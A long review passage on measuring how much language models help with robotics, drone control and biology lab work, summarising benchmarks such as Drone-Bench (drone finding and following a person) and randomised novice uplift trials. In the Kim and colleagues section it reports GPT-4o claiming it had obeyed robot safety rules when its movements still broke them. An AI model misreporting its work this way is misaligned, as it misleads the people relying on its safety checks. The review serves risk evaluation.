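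The main limitation of these tests is that they have no human participants, so they measure autonomy rather than uplift. They also usually leave out connecting to the robot, the step that decided the outcome of Project Fetch, because the evaluators have already connected the model to the simulated robot.

A simulator can also be paused, and Berman and colleagues paused theirs while a model chose each leg movement. Controlling the legs in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and a model needed 2.5 to 5 seconds for each one. A real robot would have fallen over during the wait, so the test shows what a model could do if it were much faster.

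### Training a simulated robot dog

Anthropic got the idea for Project Fetch from a simulator-based system-card test in which Claude had to train a controller for a four-legged robot.

In this kind of task, the model typically writes a reward function, which scores the robot's behaviour, and designs a separate neural network that controls the robot by turning sensor readings into joint movements. A training program then runs the network on simulated robots and adjusts it to earn higher scores. If the reward is badly chosen, the robot can learn the wrong behaviour. For example, a robot rewarded only for the height of its body might learn to jump instead of stand.

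Anthropic compared each run's score with a threshold. According to *Claude 4*, an online primer that summarises the system card, Opus 4 crossed the threshold in one run, with a score of 1.25. Yet Anthropic later cited Claude's failure to do this work autonomously as a reason for Project Fetch. Both statements can be true if only that run went well.

Newer models do better at similar work. Berman and colleagues gave models four hours, a graphics processor and up to 32 simulated robots running in parallel to train a controller that would get a Unitree Go2 to its feet. GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview trained the best controllers, and the Claude models improved from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 and again to Mythos Preview. But when the starting positions included the robot lying on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand.

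On simpler problems, such as balancing a pendulum, nearly all the models did worse when they trained a controller than when they wrote one in ordinary code. Training involves more decisions that depend on each other, and mistakes take longer to find.

### The five sub-tasks of Drone-Bench

Drone-Bench, the benchmark that came out of Project Pilot, tests whether a model can write software that makes a drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. Anthropic chose this task because it has legitimate uses, such as search and rescue, but can also be abused. Andon Labs built the benchmark in consultation with Anthropic and ran the tests. Anthropic has no access to the benchmark, which reduces the risk that it trains its models on the answers.

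| Sub-task | What the model has to work with | What its program must do |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct | Videos of the office | Build a 3D model and turn it into a flat map of obstacles |
| Localise | Video frames taken from known positions | Match the drone's current view to a place on the map |
| Navigate | The obstacle map | Plan a path between rooms and fly it, correcting for imprecise controls |
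| Detect | A photograph of the person's face | Draw a box around that person in each frame of the drone's video |
| Follow | The boxes from the detector | Keep the person in the centre of the picture and at a steady distance |

Algorithms for all of these sub-tasks already exist. A model has to recognise which ones it needs, adapt them to this drone and this office, and get them to work while the drone is flying.

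Andon Labs scores the sub-tasks separately, so a model that fails at reconstruction can still score on face detection. In Project Fetch, the steps depended on one another. But dividing the job this way also favours mapping the space first. Drone-Bench gives no credit for finding someone without a map, though a person looking for a colleague in an unfamiliar office would start walking and learn the layout on the way.

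### A baseline written by people with coding agents

To pass a sub-task, a model has to match a program that Andon Labs' staff wrote with the help of AI coding agents. The staff also completed the whole task with the real drone by combining their five programs, so the five sub-tasks are enough to complete it.

Anthropic says it chose this baseline because few people now write software without AI. It describes the staff as AI experts but not full-time roboticists, which makes them similar to the participants in Project Fetch. The baseline would probably have been lower if people had worked without AI, and it could have been higher if specialists with AI had made a major effort.

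Drone-Bench therefore makes a different comparison from an uplift trial. If Y is the score on a sub-task:

Drone-Bench margin = Y(model alone) − Y(person with model)

A model that outperforms unassisted people may still do better with a human partner. Once the model alone matches people who use AI, performance is no longer a reason to keep a person involved. Comparing the model only with unassisted people cannot show whether it has reached that point.

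The comparison is imperfect because the model under test may be newer than the agents that helped write the baseline. If the staff scored 100 with an older agent and a new model scores 105 alone, the same staff might score 120 with the new model. A model that passes the baseline can therefore do as well as people working with an older agent, but people may still be able to improve its results.

### Best runs, average runs and a real flight

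Andon Labs first tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models generally got further on every sub-task. The models did best at detection and following, and worst at reconstruction and localisation.

Claude Fable 5 had the best results. In the best of ten simulated runs, it passed the baseline on every sub-task except reconstruction, where the leading score was about 47% of the baseline. Its average run passed the baseline on three sub-tasks rather than four.

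The best of ten is a generous measure. A model that reaches the baseline in only one run out of five will do so at least once in ten independent runs with a probability of:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

The best result is useful for noticing a new ability early, and it suits a user who can test ten programs and keep the best. It is of little use for predicting how a drone will perform when it has to work the first time. Across the models, average results trailed the best results by about six months. If that gap persists, consistent performance will follow a model's first success by about half a year, though this estimate comes from one benchmark and a short period.

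Fable 5 succeeded partly because it checked its work before submitting it. In one run, it estimated the tilt of the drone's camera to within four degrees by analysing the lines of grout on the floor. In another, it built its own rough simulation to test its program for following a person. The simulated room did not match the one in the benchmark, but the model still caught some simple bugs.

Fable 5 also attempted the complete task with the real drone. It detected and followed the person noticeably better than the baseline programs did, but it could not navigate between rooms, and it flew the drone into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway. Errors in its map had caused errors in localisation and navigation. Even if each step's success were independent of the others, five steps that each work 90% of the time would all work in only 59% of attempts.

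Anthropic thought that models lacked only the ability to do reconstruction, and that success at the whole task would come suddenly once a model could do it. *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* (Bloj, 2026) reported on 21 September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model to pass Drone-Bench, beating the AI-assisted baseline on all five sub-tasks. *El increíble alcance del GPT-6 Astra* (El Colombiano) describes Andon Labs using Astra with a physical drone to identify, find and follow particular people.

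The drone was a cheap consumer model, according to OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person*. Anthropic acknowledges that Project Pilot tested slow flight in a single office floor plan with a limited number of people, and that Andon Labs did not test outdoors in large crowds. A program that passes these tests could still lose its target in a busy street.

### Writing a program or steering step by step

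In Drone-Bench, the model writes a program that flies the drone. A model could instead look at an image, choose a movement such as three metres forward, and look again. Andon Labs found that this approach made the drone much too slow to follow anyone and that models were very bad at it.

In the tests by Berman and colleagues, a model usually took 5 to 15 seconds to respond to one or two images, even without extended reasoning. This delay, which a finished program does not have, is a serious obstacle on its own. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 7 to 21 metres in that time, which is enough to leave the room.

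Models also make poor decisions when they steer drones. *MissionBench* (Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 120 simulated drone missions, such as inspecting a roof, patrolling a coast or dropping medical supplies in a yard. Each model received one instruction and then repeatedly decided where to fly, how to position the drone and what to report. Even the best models succeeded in fewer than 35% of missions. Some declared a mission complete before they reached the target. Others stopped near the target at an angle from which they could not inspect it, or moved back and forth around one point until time ran out.

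*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026) introduced DroneCATS, another benchmark for step-by-step control. After each camera image, the model chooses one of four actions: fly toward a point in the image, turn on the spot, think, or declare that it has arrived. Ordinary software converts the choice into flight commands and holds the drone in place while the model thinks. Results from real drones broadly matched those from the simulations.

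The small models in this benchmark often flew well but were bad at judging when they had finished. The DroneCATS paper reports that Qwen3.5-9B reached the target zone in 90% of its attempts to approach a visible object but converted only 35% into successes, because it declared its arrival too early or not at all. When small models commanded four drones at once, they copied the same coordinate into four different camera views. A few lines of code that stopped the drone at a set distance might fix many of the failed approaches, but the benchmark is meant to test models without that kind of help.

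Small additions to the software around a model can greatly improve its results. Berman and colleagues let models steer a simulated Go2 with a ready-made walking controller, so the models only had to choose its speed and direction. Mythos Preview averaged 54 points out of 100 over eleven navigation tasks in its best setting. A compass reading improved the results in every configuration tested, because the models had trouble keeping track of the robot's position and heading. With a simulated robot arm, a movable cursor that gave the distance to objects raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks from 6% to 32%.

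Results on a real Go2 generally matched these simulations, but the real trials also produced failures that an evaluator might not think to simulate. When the target was reflected in a glass door, Grok 4.1 Fast sent the robot toward the door until the researchers stopped it. No model completed a full loop of the office corridors using the camera alone.

Models quickly got better at controlling robots directly in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could specify the exact positions of a robot's gripper, whereas earlier general-purpose models had given high-level instructions to specialised robotics models. Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, but still paused for seconds between movements. In November, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver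 momentum ahead of IPO* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, more than twice Astra's 29.8%. Poor results with older models are therefore weak evidence about the limits of step-by-step control.

Writing code does not remove every physical difficulty either. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test that the company Artificial Analysis released on 25 November 2026. Nine models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task before it faced unfamiliar scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 57.5. All nine models got full marks for navigating a warehouse, but none put any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes in the rack. In Project Fetch, too,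 getting to the ball was easier than controlling it.

Models can also combine the two approaches by sending several movements at once. Laurente-Ticong reports that in a test with real robot arms, Astra stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software. New software let the model adjust the arms' speed and send several commands without waiting for another response. With it, Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts, and its median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The model was the same in both cases, so a benchmark score measures a model together with its control software.

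### Holder's DroneBench

A separate benchmark has almost the same name. Holder, an aerospace engineer, created DroneBench in early 2026 to test the control engineering that Drone-Bench mostly takes for granted. It has four tasks:

- experiment with an unknown system and work out how to bring it to a chosen target;
- estimate a drone's position and velocity from infrequent GPS and accelerometer readings;
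- design a controller that flies a simulated drone to within 10 centimetres of a target;
- train a model that looks at an image of an arrow and gives the direction of travel.

For full credit, the solutions must also work in imperfect conditions. The flight controller, for example, must still work if the drone's mass is 10% higher or lower than expected. Models can run code and submit between 15 and 30 attempts, depending on the task, but they have access only to the requirements, not the scoring program.

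Holder found that Claude's success rate rose from about 20% to 60% in three months, and that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at least some of the time on every task. The arrow task was expensive, so he ran it only once per model. He also made it unusually easy in some respects by supplying clear images and a function that generated the training data. The benchmark used no real hardware, and Holder calls it in some sense the easiest possible version of such a test.

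Holder solved all the tasks himself, most of them in an hour or two, so DroneBench has an expert for comparison but no novices. He still argues that a model that often completes these tasks alone can easily help non-experts build autonomous systems, and he cites Project Fetch in support. He adds that the remaining failures would be hard to fix without prior knowledge, which could limit the help a beginner gets.

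## User studies of novices programming robots with language models

Unlike Holder, researchers in robotics and human-computer interaction have studied real users, but mostly to design better programming tools rather than to measure how much a language model helps. One of their studies is close to an uplift trial.

### An assistant for building behaviour trees

In *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees*, Styrud, Iovino and colleagues (2026) tested an AI assistant with 60 people in Sweden. Participants used a drag-and-drop editor to build behaviour trees, which are branching diagrams of the conditions a robot checks and the actions it takes. The robot works through the tree repeatedly from the top. Participants had 15 minutes for each of three tasks with a simulated mobile robot arm: arranging cubes and a bowl, setting a table, and sorting rubbish into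 bins.

The assistant combined GPT-4 with three older techniques. GPT-4 turned a goal written in ordinary language into conditions the robot could check. A planner then looked for actions that would meet those conditions, and GPT-4 suggested missing conditions if the planner got stuck. Finally, two optimisation methods improved the tree by trial and error in the simulator.

Every participant did one task with the full assistant, one with no AI, and one with a version of the assistant that lacked one of its four components. Styrud and colleagues randomised the assignments, balanced the order, and registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance. They also ran the assistant 300 times without a person, starting from the goals participants had set.

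A program scored each tree, mainly by how far the objects were from their proper places during the run. It also penalised large trees, failed actions and unnecessary movement. On the published scale, a tree that fails at once scores 0 and the best tree by any participant scores 100.

| Who built the tree | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Person with the full assistant | 91.1 |
| Person with an assistant lacking Bayesian optimisation | 90.4 |
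| Full assistant alone, after a person set the goal | 88.1 |
| Person with an assistant lacking genetic programming | 82.0 |
| Person with an assistant lacking the planner | 43.4 |
| Person with an assistant lacking the language model | 39.9 |
| Person without AI | 30.2 |

The uplift from the full assistant was 61 points, with an implied 95% confidence interval of about 53 to 69. Unlike the twofold speed-up in Project Fetch, this difference is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

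The language model's share of the uplift is harder to determine. Removing GPT-4 lowered scores by 52 points and removing the planner lowered them by 48. Together these drops far exceed the total uplift of 61 points because each component needed the other. With either one removed, the assistant's initial suggestion did not complete any part of the task. People who had GPT-4 and the optimisers but no planner scored only 13 points more than people with no AI, and that difference was not statistically significant. How much the same model helps a beginner can therefore depend heavily on the software around it.

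People added only about three points to what the assistant achieved alone (95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 4.8), a difference that is small but probably real. Styrud and colleagues conclude that people still play an important role. The "assistant alone" had already received its goal from a person. The score may also understate what people contributed, because the assistant was optimising exactly this score, while a person might have wanted a tree that a colleague could easily understand.

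The full assistant also made participants' scores much more alike, reducing the standard deviation from 35 points without AI to 9. Since the highest score anyone achieved was 100, someone who could score 80 unaided could gain at most 20 points, while someone who scored near zero could gain 90. Individual gains therefore probably varied widely around the average of 61 points.

Some participants gained less than they could have because they didn't trust the assistant. They thought they could do better than a suggestion that already solved the task, so they didn't load it, and then failed to find a solution themselves. Their scores still count towards the 61 points.

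Three features of the study limit how well its results apply to beginners programming robots. Most participants were engineering or computing students or professional software developers. On a five-point scale, they rated their familiarity with programming at 3.9 and with behaviour trees at 2.1, so they could already program but were new to behaviour trees. A supervisor watched their screens to make sure they didn't look for solutions online, so participants working without AI had only an editor, a five-minute video and a one-page summary. A control group with internet search might have done better. Finally, the tasks were deliberately simple, and the simulated robot was already connected.

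### When everyone has a language model

Many studies in this field give all participants a language model and vary the tool built around it. They measure:

Y(model with new design) − Y(model with old design)

This approach measures the value of a design, not of the model. *SkillComposer* (Woods and Seifi, 2026), *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) and *RoboBlockly Studio* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) all used it.

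| Study | Participants | What everyone had | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woods and Seifi | 12 adults, beginners at most in programming or robotics | A model that turns instructions into robot programs | A second model that checks the programs, and a store of reusable skills |
| Kim and colleagues | 18 adults | A chat with GPT-4o, which programs a robot arm | Automatic safety checks with one-click fixes |
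| Li and colleagues | 32 students aged 15 to 18 who had never programmed | A block editor with GPT-4o as a tutor | A real robot that runs the programs |

In the SkillComposer study, each of the 12 participants directed a simulated care robot with both SkillComposer and a plain language model. Eleven managed to rearrange objects on a table with SkillComposer, compared with six using the plain model. They also needed fewer prompts with SkillComposer, averaging 1.9 instead of 5.8. Eleven participants prepared a meal with each system. Nine succeeded in feeding the simulated patient with the plain model, compared with eight using SkillComposer.

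The feeding result is surprising because Woods and Seifi had also tested both systems without participants, using prompts they wrote themselves. On prompts that asked for several feeding steps, the plain model succeeded 2% of the time and SkillComposer 100%. This gap disappeared with real users. The tasks were not identical, but a likely reason is that participants could send as many prompts as they liked and learned to give the plain model one small step at a time. Woods and Seifi add that feeding often needed small corrections at the end, which favoured the faster system. A benchmark that allows one prompt per task can therefore be a poor guide to which system helps beginners more.

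People with little or no programming experience completed 26 of 36 tasks using only the plain model. This is encouraging evidence that beginners can direct a robot through a language model. The uplift is unknown, though, because nobody measured how many tasks the participants would have completed without the model, when they would have had to learn the simulator's commands or move the robot by hand.

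Kim and colleagues compared separate groups with and without their safety checks, which look for problems such as collisions, excessive speed and places where the arm could trap a hand. Participants had ten minutes for each task. In a recycling task, the group with the checks averaged 6.8 out of 10 for program quality and the group without them averaged 5.6 (p = 0.026). The averages in a sorting task were 6.7 and 5.4 (p = 0.027). In the hardest task, preparing breakfast, they were 5.6 and 3.9, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.22).

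Several limitations weaken these results. The score used the same five checks that had given one group its feedback, so that group could revise its programs to pass them. The score also did not measure whether the robot finished the job. A common correction for making three comparisons would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, which none of the three results would meet. The recruitment criteria did not require participants to be novices.

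A smaller test in the same paper is more informative about the risks for beginners. Kim and colleagues put the safety rules in GPT-4o's instructions and prompted it to check its own programs. GPT-4o often wrote that it had followed the rules, for instance by reducing the robot's speed, when the resulting movements still broke them. Checks based on the robot's simulated movements caught these errors. Someone without robotics training could easily have believed GPT-4o's reports. One participant in the main study admitted pressing the fix button without really examining what it changed.

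Li and colleagues gave their students two 30-minute sessions, one with a real wheeled robot and one without. The students solved an average of 1.3 out of 4 logic and problem-solving puzzles before the sessions and 2.9 afterwards, a statistically significant gain. The cause is unclear because every student had the AI tutor and used the robot in one session. The improvement could have come from the tutor, the robot, the programming exercises or practice with the puzzles.

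The comparison between the sessions is more useful. The median frustration rating was 2 with the robot and 12 without it, and 30 of the 32 students preferred having the robot. Li and colleagues partly credit the AI tutor for this lower frustration, but students had the tutor in both sessions. The students also asked better questions with the robot. After seeing it take a wrong turn, they tended to ask the tutor about that step, whereas without the robot they often just asked for a hint. A model may therefore help beginners more when they can see what their program does. An animated robot on the screen might have had the same effect, but the researchers did not test one.

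### Where beginners get stuck

In *Robo-Blocks*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) observed 14 people with at most beginner-level programming skills as they programmed Misty, a small social robot. GPT-4o helped them write a story about the robot, divided it into programming goals, and suggested which blocks to use. All the participants used the same system, so the study had no comparison group, but it shows how a model's help can fail.

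The most serious problem was that the model gave hints about functions that did not exist, and four participants could not program one of their goals as a result. One of them wanted Misty to do something every hour, and the model recommended a timer block that the editor did not have. People searched the menus for blocks like this, assuming they had overlooked them. A list of the robot's abilities had been on the screen while they planned their programs, but it did not prevent the confusion.

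An experienced programmer would probably have suspected the hint much sooner. In Project Fetch, the control team lost hours to false claims on the internet, whereas here they came from the model itself. Beginners are poorly equipped to recognise either kind. But software can catch some of these mistakes. SkillComposer, for example, rejects any program that uses a function the robot lacks and prompts the model to try again.

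Models can also mislead beginners by rejecting correct work. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether students had solved each task, and it sometimes marked unusual but working programs as wrong. A student who trusts that judgment may abandon a good solution. Students can check the judgment by running the program on the robot.

### Comparison with Project Fetch

These studies have three advantages over Project Fetch. Several of them tested beginners, including teenagers who had never programmed, whereas Anthropic's participants were professionals who used Claude every day. Three of the studies tested each person under more than one condition. Styrud and colleagues also collected more data, with 180 results from 60 participants who each did three tasks, compared with Project Fetch's two teams.

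The third advantage is ethics review. Woods and Seifi, Li and colleagues, and Sato and colleagues all had approval from their institutions, and Li and colleagues also obtained written consent from parents. Anthropic's account of Project Fetch doesn't mention an ethics review. An independent committee would probably have asked whether employees felt free to decline their employer's invitation, and how the organisers would stop a robot from hitting someone.

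But the academic studies leave out much of what made Project Fetch difficult. The researchers had already connected the robots and written the basic commands. In SkillComposer, for example, the model started with five functions, including ones for grasping and releasing an object. Participants didn't have to choose between contradictory instructions for connecting to a camera, or decode lidar data. The tasks took minutes instead of a day. The studies therefore show how novices instruct a robot that is already set up, but provide little evidence about whether they could get an unfamiliar one running.

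The papers appeared in 2026 but also used older models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024. Newer models would probably invent fewer functions and need fewer corrections, so the failures described here may now be less common. In the behaviour-tree study, a better model could have raised the scores only slightly, since people with the full assistant were already close to the best score anyone achieved.

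### Beginners with and without a model

An Arduino, a small circuit board that beginners can program to read sensors and switch motors on and off, would be a cheap choice of hardware for an uplift trial with people who cannot program. *PCEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on this kind of hardware, cites research on how ChatGPT affects the performance, interest, confidence and programming ability of novice Arduino programmers.

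An experiment on programming without hardware had a clear result. *Interactions with Prompt Problems* (2024) describes the study, by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, in which half of the students could use Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. Those students performed better and finished faster than the others, and they did no worse when they later had to modify code without it.

Both Project Fetch teams guessed that the people without Claude had learned more. In the Codex experiment, at least, using a model did not leave beginners less able to work without one. That result may no longer hold, because Codex wrote short pieces of code, while a current model can write and test the whole program, giving a beginner much less reason to read it.

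## Hands-on trials in biology laboratories

A model can write a beginner's program, but in a biology laboratory it can only give advice while the beginner does the work by hand. Laboratory trials still help in judging what AI does for people working with hardware, because they are the most developed uplift trials in which novices carry out physical work. The planning studies of 2024, by contrast, ended with written answers. Epoch AI, a research institute, argued in 2025 that text-based tests of biological risk may miss important physical bottlenecks, and that answering the sceptics would probably require trials of physical work.

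### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials. The research organisation Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. By then, models were already doing very well on written tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by a member of the trial team (METR, 2026). It was unclear whether a novice could turn such answers into laboratory results.

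Active Site advertised for participants at universities, on social media and at community events around Boston. It accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory work. About four-fifths were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so many knew the subject but were new to the laboratory, much as the Project Fetch participants knew software but were new to robots. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before random assignment.

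An independent statistician assigned 77 people to the assisted arm and 76 to the control arm. The assisted arm could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that can block dangerous requests. The control arm could use search engines, videos and online textbooks, and could read forums but not post on them. Active Site blocked AI tools on the control arm's devices and network, including the AI summaries in search results. The two arms worked in separate spaces. Four control participants later reported some use of AI, but excluding them from the analysis did not change the conclusions.

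The trial had 39 sessions of four hours, and participants attended 37 on average. They worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus that does not cause disease, and measuring RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The primary endpoint, which the researchers registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed the middle three tasks, which represent the core of the work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

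Participants knew whether they had a model, but the people who judged their samples did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed those from the two arms before anyone assessed them.

| Outcome | Assisted arm | Control arm | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell-growing task, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
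| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The models gave no detectable help on the primary endpoint. The best evidence of uplift is for growing cells, but it is only suggestive. Like OpenAI in 2024, the researchers used one-sided tests, which check only for improvement. They also did not correct for testing several tasks. The lowest p-value comes from an analysis that excluded people who missed too many sessions, which weakens the protection that randomisation gives, although 64 people remained in each arm.

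The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic co-sponsored the trial. The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

### A floor effect and partial progress

The primary result depends on only nine successes. With one more success in the assisted arm and one fewer in the control arm, the assisted arm would have been ahead, 6.5% to 5.3%.

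Hong and colleagues had expected many more successes. They chose the trial's size by assuming that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the assisted arm would complete the core tasks. In a survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, which were still far too high. Because so few people in the control arm succeeded, a severe floor effect, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

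The researchers fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks. It accounted for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between people, and used the evidence from each task to inform the estimates for the others. With five tasks for each of 153 people, there were 765 results instead of 153, although results from the same person are related. The researchers estimated that access to a language model made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

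This does not contradict the primary result. For completing all three core tasks, the assisted arm's success rate was 0.79 times the control arm's, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so both analyses are compatible with an effect of 1.42 and with no effect. The Bayesian estimate is more precise, but it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would have been because the researchers chose the analysis after the trial.

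The difference in completion rates can also understate the benefit because it leaves out partial progress. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the typical control participant completes four while the typical assisted participant completes six. Nearly everyone in both groups fails the task, so the difference in completion rates is about zero even though the model helped.

The researchers divided four of the trial's tasks into 22 steps, and the assisted arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A separate analysis of how far people got on each task put the probability that the models helped between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The count of 21 is weaker evidence than it looks because each step requires the ones before it, so one early advantage can show up at every later step.

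Getting further through a task is only valuable if it leads to a result. The assisted arm completed the cell-growing task about six days earlier on average, which is a practical gain. On the DNA task, its members requested materials sooner but were no better at requesting the right ones. A longer trial might have shown whether the people who were ahead would have finished. Project Fetch left a similar question open about the autonomous fetch.

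### The small pilots

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. The task took three days, and anyone who failed could try again.

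Three people with ChatGPT and one without it finished on the first attempt. After two attempts, the totals were four and three. Chemical analysis confirmed the intended product for three people with ChatGPT and two without.

Even if ChatGPT had no effect, a first-attempt difference at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably made the groups' results more similar, as the hint did in Project Fetch.

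Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an even smaller study from 2024. Eight people followed basic laboratory protocols, some with a version of Claude and the rest with only the internet. Anthropic found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude, and this ceiling effect left little room for uplift to show. The company took the result as a sign that tacit knowledge, or practical skill that is hard to put into words, may be less of a barrier than many people assume. With only eight participants and simple tasks, the study is weak evidence for that conclusion.

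Together, the three trials show that choosing a task is hard. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend one that almost nobody in the control arm can complete, which leaves room to measure any uplift. The trial with 153 people met that condition, but its primary endpoint revealed little because almost nobody in the assisted arm could complete the tasks either.

Romero-Severson and colleagues propose reducing this risk by dividing the work into segments and letting everyone start each segment afresh, even if they failed the previous one. Scheduled help in a robot trial would serve the same purpose.

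### Description or statistical power

Based on their pilot, the Los Alamos researchers argue that uplift studies should not aim for statistical power or test formal hypotheses. They say people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would instead record in detail what participants do at each stage, which mistakes they make and how they use the model.

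Their own observations are good evidence that this is useful. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. Volunteers also found its voice and frequent questions distracting. The researchers switched to a text-based model, which seemed to solve the button problem, but its long answers slowed volunteers down. A developer could act on these observations immediately, and a success rate would not have captured them.

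They still want large studies where possible, because a large study is more likely to capture rare but important events. As a rough guide, they suggest that the assisted arm should be about as large as the inverse of the probability that a malicious user would give up after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the arm would have 100 people. The reasoning is that such a user would keep trying until something with a 1% chance happened. But if an event happens to 1% of participants, a group of 100 has a probability of seeing it at least once of:

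1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

Raising this to 95% would take about 300 people. The rule also doesn't cover the control arm, so researchers can use it to learn that something is possible, but not how much the model contributed.

The main objection to relying on description is that a company deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards can't do much with an account of mistakes unless it also knows roughly how much the model raises the chance of success. Gupta and colleagues accept that qualitative testing is good at uncovering ways a model can fail or cause harm, but argue that it is not a stable basis for deciding whether access to a model gives non-experts a systematic advantage. They want researchers to set the criteria and the baseline beforehand and then estimate the effect statistically.

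Even an uncertain estimate can inform such a decision. The Bayesian interval from the 153-person trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not raise success on a typical task by more than about 2.6 times. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that surveyed forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a hypothetical future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The 2025 result is fairly reassuring about those models for a company that would act only at fivefold uplift, but not for one that would act at twofold, because the interval includes two.

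The estimate does not show why the models helped so little. To learn why, researchers need the kind of record that Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend. The larger trial shows that one study can provide both the estimate and the record. Its organisers kept chat logs and search histories and recorded how far each person got. Such trials are expensive, so small descriptive pilots will remain common, but their success rates deserve little weight because the pilots are small.

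### Four times the accuracy on a computer

A study of similar subject matter, done on computers instead of in a laboratory, had a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scores from experts working without AI were available for four of the eight problem sets, and the novices with language models beat the experts on three of those four.

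The design was less strict than the laboratory trial's. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one task each in one condition. The researchers could not rule out that control participants used AI elsewhere, which would make the measured uplift too small. A few participants also found some of the questions posted online. These limitations probably do not explain a fourfold difference.

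*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, compares the two studies and infers that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. This inference is reasonable, but the studies also differed in their participants, time limits and scoring, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of physical work. Model quality probably doesn't explain the difference in results, because participants in both studies could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

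### Why the laboratory result was smaller

Tacit skill is the most obvious candidate explanation. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Watching someone handle cells may teach a beginner more than reading a description.

But the pattern across tasks does not fit this explanation very well. Growing cells was supposed to depend heavily on tacit skill, yet more than half of the control group succeeded, and the models seemed to help most on this task. The models caused more trouble on the DNA task, where participants needed correct information about sequences and materials but often got wrong answers.

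*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the participants' conversations with the models. The analysis, by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit skill was not the only barrier.

Participants may also have used the models badly. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the assisted participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an easy way to ask about something on the bench. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, but this is weak evidence either way, because people who are stuck have more reason to ask for help. In the computer-based study, models working alone often outperformed the novices using them. Poor use therefore limited the uplift there too, and it can explain the gap between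 the studies only if it reduced the uplift more in the laboratory.

The length of a trial and whether it measures planning or execution probably matter as well. Suppose a novice needs both a correct plan and the skill to carry it out. To use invented numbers, 20% of novices might find a correct plan in a single day with the web, and 80% with a model. Over eight weeks, the control arm has time to catch up, and the figures might be 60% and 85%. If only one in ten people with a correct plan can carry it out, 6% of the control arm and 8.5% of the assisted arm will succeed, a difference that a trial with 153 people could not detect. The same model can therefore look very useful in one study and almost useless in the other, even if its advice is equally good in both.

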